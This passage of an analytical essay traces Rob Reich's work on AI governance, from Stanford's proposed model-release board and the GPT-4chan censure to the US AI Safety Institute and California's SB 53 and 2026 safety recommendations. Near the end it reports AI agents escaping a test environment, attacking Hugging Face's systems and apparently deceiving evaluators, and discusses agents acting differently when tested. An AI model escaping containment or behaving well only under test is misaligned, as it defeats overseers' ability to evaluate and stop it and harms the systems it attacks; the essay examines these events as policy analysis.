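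2. She submits two or three pages. She reports her results on a smaller model, asks for the weights and some computing time, and promises to delete any personal details she finds and to warn the developer before she publishes.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the scientific merit and importance of the project and her plan for managing its risks. One of them worries that the weights might leak, so she agrees to work with them on the developer's computers. The board recommends approval.
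4. The developer approves, rejects or defers the proposal. It does not have to follow the board.
5. If the developer has approved, it gives her the access.

Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a series of such decisions. They said they cared less about which release policy was right than about how the community should arrive at one. They also rejected the common use of "democratizing AI" to mean giving everyone access, because democracy is a way of governing together through fair procedures. Reich had made much the same argument against technologists in "System Error".

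The fourth step undercuts this because it leaves each developer with the last word, even though Liang and colleagues had objected to developers deciding alone. A company that feared an embarrassing result could turn the privacy researcher down, and the board could only tell the wider community that it had recommended otherwise. Developers would probably not have joined a board that could overrule them, and nobody could have made them join. But the plan falls well short of the standard set in "System Error", which held that such choices should not belong to one company.

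The board would also have examined the wrong people. An outside researcher would have had to justify her plans and her ethics, while the developer, who built the model and whose conduct worried Reich, would only have had to justify a refusal. The ESR puts the burden of justification on the people building the technology.

The plan also covers only access for researchers, not release to users, whether for testing or in finished products. Even a fully working board would have had no say in OpenAI's decision to open ChatGPT to the public about six months later. A board would also have little to decide about a model whose weights were already public.

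The board does not seem to have started work. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, published in February 2023, Irene Solaiman of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face credited the Stanford proposal with making room for discussion, but wrote that the field still had no standards body for release and nobody responsible for convening one. Developers largely decided for themselves. Solaiman also described how easily a staged release can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted computers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. In 2026 American developers still choose when to release a model and to whom, although state laws and government testing now put some pressure on them.

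### The censure of GPT-4chan

Less than three weeks after the board proposal, a developer released a model in a way that hardly anyone in the field would defend. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had further trained GPT-J, an openly available language model, on more than three million threads from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is full of racist and misogynist posts. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that they wrote 30,000 posts, about a tenth of all posts on the board while they were active. On June 3, 2022, Kilcher revealed this in a video and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

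Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, called it an experiment on people who had not consented, many of them under age. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student, reconstructed the events in The Gradient (2022). Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when its feature for restricting access to the model was not yet ready. Hugging Face then rushed out the feature and soon afterwards removed the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

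Kilcher described the project as a prank. He challenged his critics to name one concrete instance of harm, and argued that anyone could do the same with existing models. He said that users of that board expect bots and vile language, and that he had not published the code for the bots. He pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. He took this as a sign that the test was flawed.

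The demand for a concrete victim is the weakest part of this defense. Kurenkov compared it to publishing a malware kit and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had reported an attack. Kilcher's argument that the tools already existed is stronger, but a model already tuned to produce hate speech saves a troll some work. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, considers Kilcher's test result a legitimate contribution to research. Kurenkov disagrees, because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so a small gain means little. Either way, Kilcher could have reported the score without deceiving anyone on 4chan or giving the model to the public.

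On June 21 Liang and Reich published a statement for AI researchers to sign. They conceded that the field had no shared norms for developing and deploying such models, but argued that its members still had to condemn clearly irresponsible conduct. They accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on toxic text, for example to detect hate speech. But they condemned the deployment, in which Kilcher had passed off tens of thousands of hateful posts as human, and wrote that his actions "deserve censure". The statement had 360 signatories by July 5, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, from universities and from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in the field, signed, as did Kurenkov and Reich's co-author Sahami.

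This was close to what Reich had asked for in his interview, with prominent scientists speaking up and competitors agreeing on one limit. The condemnation came too late to affect the model, which Hugging Face had removed at least eleven days earlier. Reich ranks a single company's rules lowest, but here they did more than the profession's condemnation because so many developers share their models through Hugging Face. The copies elsewhere still support his reason for the ranking.

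Annette Vee of the University of Pittsburgh questioned whether the signatories could speak for anyone but themselves. By her account, a few hundred credentialed researchers were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who use free tools and belong to no institution. She asked whether "the AI community" exists and, if so, who should control its rules. This is a serious problem for professional norms, since a profession can exclude only people who want to belong to it. Even professionals agreed less than the list of names suggests. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language technology researchers held that developers are responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

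Vee also asked whether the makers of Kilcher's tools deserved censure, including the researchers who had collected the 4chan posts. Antonis Papasavva, the dataset's lead author, was one of the 360 signatories. His position is consistent, because the statement allows for research on toxic text and he had published the posts for that purpose. Still, the dataset stayed online, where others could use it as Kilcher had.

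The censure probably did not harm Kilcher's career. Liang and Reich did not ask conferences to turn him away or journals to reject his papers, the penalties Reich describes in the case of He Jiankui. As Vee notes, Kilcher had worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over the project. His audience was on YouTube, where the video soon became his fifth most viewed. It carried no advertising, but Kurenkov thought the controversy had clearly been good for Kilcher, and observed that criticizing a person achieves little when controversy was the aim. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages for speaking out, and Kilcher condemned those messages.

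Kilcher may have lost invitations or collaborators without anyone reporting it. But in 2025 Reich, who had helped write the censure, still had no example of an outcast, so he evidently did not count Kilcher as one.

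## From professional norms to public oversight (2024 to 2026)

Reich next tried to develop the profession's norms from inside government. He was a senior advisor at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 17, 2025, on loan from Stanford at no cost to the government. The Biden administration had set up the institute after its October 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, and its main task was to test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

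In Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), an interview given as he started the job, Reich said he would bring universities, nonprofits and professional associations into the institute's work so that it heard from more than companies. He also hoped to use the post as a "bully pulpit", as he put it in his 2025 talk on safety institutes, to make the AI field mature faster.

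The institute studied how to test AI models and designed tests for particular dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It also spread these methods abroad, and in San Francisco in November 2024 it helped launch an international network of safety institutes with nine countries and the European Union as members.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute had no power to regulate, so it could not make a company hand over a model or stop a release after a bad test result. Congress had never authorized or funded it, so it ran on what Reich calls "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. In the summer of 2024 it had only 20 to 25 people.

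Two months after leaving, Reich still hoped the institute would survive the change of administration. He thought its narrow focus on national security would help, because the Trump administration had as much reason as its predecessor to worry about biological weapons. He was mostly right. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had served as a pretext for regulation and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he kept the voluntary testing for national security risks.

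### Law and norms together

At the institute, Reich settled on the term "AI governance". He prefers it to "AI ethics" or "AI policy" because it covers both law, policy and regulation from government and norms, standards and responsibilities from the profession.

Reich's example is digital watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content that software can later recognize. A government could easily pass a law requiring watermarks, but he argues that the law is "functionally inert" unless engineers have agreed on a standard. The law would not settle which signal to use, how well it must survive cropping, or how often a detector may mistake a real photograph for a fake. Lawmakers lack the expertise to decide such things, and Reich doesn't think it is their job.

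The example also shows the reverse failure. Without a law, people could avoid a watermarking standard, like the text repository Reich proposed in 2022, by using a model from a company that didn't take part. Reich gives more weight to the first failure.

Reich himself noted in 2024 that most of the technical experts work for the companies. Standards set by the profession may therefore turn out to be the companies' own standards. His answer was to involve more groups. The institute had a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society organizations. Outsiders could express their views through it, which is much less than having a say in the result.

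### Why outside testing suited the companies

In 2023 the leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to let outsiders test new models before release. The US AI Safety Institute got its own access through later agreements, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

Reich took no part in the 2023 negotiations, but he doubts they were hard, because the arrangement served the companies. Their staff knew how fast the models were improving and how badly people might misuse them. If a disaster came, a company that had let the government test its model could say it had not been "grading our own homework", which might also limit its liability. The arrangement was also voluntary, so it did little to restrict the companies.

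This explains his worry that people would mistake the institute for a safety certification agency. Its tests covered a few grave risks and could not show whether a chatbot gave sound medical advice or treated job applicants fairly. The staff repeatedly said so, but the companies benefited from the tests because they could point to them, so the misunderstanding was to some extent inherent in the arrangement.

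As of March 2025, Reich knew of no company that had withdrawn from the commitments. This is weak evidence that the commitments worked, because companies had little reason to withdraw from promises that nobody could enforce.

Reich is harsher about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how people could misuse it. He compares the companies' version to throwing spaghetti at the wall. Each company makes up its own procedure, calls it red teaming and puts it on its website. Suppose two companies report that in red teaming, their models gave no serious help with biological weapons. One may have paid biologists to probe the model for a month, while the other ran a few hundred automated prompts over a weekend. A reader could not tell which result to trust. Reich wants tests that another team can repeat, that work the same way across companies, and that fit into a general method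 for managing risk.

### Changing the profession through its conferences

In the 2025 talk, Reich also said he thought the profession could enforce norms through its conferences. AI researchers earn their reputations at conferences, above all at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest in machine learning. He urged researchers who care about safety to run for the conferences' boards and change what they reward. He thought it would be a mistake for NeurIPS to answer to any government body.

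To show how far the field had to go, Reich said that fewer than 10 percent of NeurIPS abstracts from 2023 and 2024 contain the word "safety" or "security", which he called a terrible allocation of talent. The figure is plausible but crude, because the search misses papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or alignment that use neither word, and it counts papers on the safety of self-driving cars. NeurIPS accepted more than 3,000 papers in 2023 and about 4,000 in 2024, so even a share below 10 percent could mean several hundred papers a year. Reich doesn't say what the right share would be.

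NeurIPS had already used some of this power. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. By 2024 authors had to report on the checklist whether they had followed the conference's code of ethics and discussed possible harms, and what safeguards they had put on any model with a high risk of misuse. The organizers reject papers that omit the checklist but accept "no" as an answer if the authors justify it, so the checklist requires disclosure more than it restricts research.

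The larger problem, which Kilcher's case had already exposed, is that exclusion does not affect everyone. If a frontier company keeps its methods secret, an engineer working on its unreleased model has no paper for NeurIPS to reject. Reich's proposal would have the most influence on academic researchers and on company scientists who care about their standing outside the company, and the least on the people building the models that worry him most.

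### California's transparency law

California offered a way to reach those people by law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and convened a group of experts instead. The legislature then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows government to check their claims.

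In September 2026 Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, published recommendations to the state on carrying out the law's transparency requirements, according to Stanford HAI. They wrote for workshops held by the California Department of Technology, which must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the law's main definitions. These decide whom the law covers:

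- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to.
- A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims conflict. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need

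6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. The developer chooses both numbers and can do this sum in advance. But the law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the line may cross it afterwards. Outsiders usually know none of these numbers.

The state could define frontier models by what they can do, which would match the danger better. But nobody could apply that definition before a model is trained, and it would make the law's coverage depend on the tests that Reich considers immature.

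The statute also requires the department to keep the definitions in line with scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". This is close to Reich's point about watermarking, because the legislature imposed the duty and left much of the technical content to experts, who still have to agree on it.

### Advising the governor

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Newsom responded in September with an executive order. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

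The order directed state agencies to speed up implementation of two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The order also called for recommendations on updating the state's safety laws, including ways to make sure someone can shut down a dangerous model, a capability the governor's office calls a "kill switch".

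Newsom named four advisers on September 23: Reich; Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and technical systems for AI; and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. One idea before them was to place outside inspectors in frontier AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Reich's statement in the announcement was about speeding up the science of testing and setting up independent assessment.

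He explained his concern that month on a panel covered in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* The other panelists, the physicist Surya Ganguli and the computer scientist Diyi Yang, focused on how the agents had coordinated. Reich worried more about what looked like deliberate deception, which outside investigators had described in their reports on the incident. He saw "genuine cause for concern" because there is no mature science to explain how frontier models behave.

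Deception matters to Reich's program because he relies so much on testing. If an agent behaves well when it detects a test and badly when it doesn't, a good result is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A kill switch has a related weakness, because somebody has to notice a problem before using it.

In an interview for *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group* (Pinney, 2026), Reich called a sandbox that no agent could escape a "band-aid". He would rather improve measurement and give policymakers better tools for understanding AI. But improving measurement doesn't rule out improving containment, and a test environment that agents can escape is dangerous however good the test is.

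Reich revealed less in November, when he interviewed Jacob Coxon in front of about 200 people at Stanford. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon called for pressure on governments to slow AI down but found political activism "kind of cringe". Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat who solved all the problems, and Coxon said yes, ideally. Reich's wording was nearly the same as the phrase he had heard at the Silicon Valley dinner he describes in "System Error", which suggests that his criticism of technocracy now extends to people who share his fears about AI.

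The state published its recommendations on November 18. The Government Operations Agency developed them in consultation with the four advisers and the state's emergency office, so they are not simply Reich's views. They go well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that:

- the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards;
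- companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The article quotes praise from a collection that Newsom's office released, so the praise is weak evidence of how companies or legislators will respond to the proposals.

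### Objections to the turn toward government

Some critics feared that AI safety work would damage NIST, whose standards carry weight because people see it as neutral. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties warned the agency that much AI safety research was self-referential and had not faced enough outside criticism. Reich shares some of this concern. He wants public bodies that do scientific work at a distance from partisan politics, and cites the Federal Reserve as an example. Unlike the Federal Reserve, the safety institute had no statute establishing it and no income of its own, which left it exposed to the next administration.

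The same problem is worse in his work for California. Newsom's office attacked President Trump when announcing both the advisers and the recommendations. An adviser can't control a governor's press releases, but the attacks make it harder to present the results as neutral science.

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom himself warned that SB 1047 might hold back useful innovation. He also wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", a concern similar to Reich's about certificates. Reich answers the objection about innovation by arguing that safety and innovation go together because people will not adopt a technology they don't trust. In 2024 he still treated this as an open question, and he has not produced much evidence to settle it since. The new recommendations also refer to standards for all AI companies. If this is meant literally, small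 firms would bear costs that SB 53 mostly spares them.

Others object to states making these rules at all. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies should not face fifty different regimes. So far the state laws differ less than this suggests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all rely mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53 also directs the state to adopt a federal definition where one exists and fits the law's purposes.

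Reich defends state action by calling states "laboratories of democracy", but the phrase fits California poorly. A state experiment normally affects the people who voted for it. California's AI rules would shape products for people everywhere, most of whom cannot vote there, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). State rules are still better than leaving the decision to the companies, which nobody elects, but by Reich's own democratic standard a federal law would be better.

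The most practical doubt is whether independent evaluation is ready for so much responsibility. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with evaluators. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Reich would agree about the science. But if the tests are as immature as he says, a law requiring them could produce the false certificates he warned about and give them the state's authority.

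### Whether Reich changed his mind

Reich's view of corporate self-regulation has changed very little since "System Error", apart from the stopgap he asked companies for in 2022. His account of the voluntary commitments in 2025 suggests that he finds them useful and knows why they were easy to get.

Reich has changed his mind about when to regulate AI. In 2022 he thought it was too early to regulate foundation models. In March 2025 he still called it "a feature, not a bug" that democracies regulate a technology only after it has matured and spread. By October 2026 he told The Stanford Daily that the dangers were no longer hypothetical and that security is one of government's oldest purposes. The state's recommendations came out two months after the executive order, which suggests the government did not want to lag behind the technology.

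Reich had partly prepared for this. In the 2025 talk, he said that policy changes either in small steps or suddenly after a catastrophe, and that too few people were drafting bold measures for the second case. The Hugging Face attack created the kind of opportunity he had described, though it was not a catastrophe, and California called on him, among others.

Reich still sees a place for professional norms, though evaluators may now be the professionals who matter most. If California makes independent testing compulsory, much will depend on whether evaluators accept money from the companies they examine, publish unwelcome results, and refuse to approve what they could not properly test. AB 1405 sets legal standards for AI auditors while their profession is still forming. The state can withhold registration from auditors who ignore those standards, but AI developers still have no comparable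 standards or registry.
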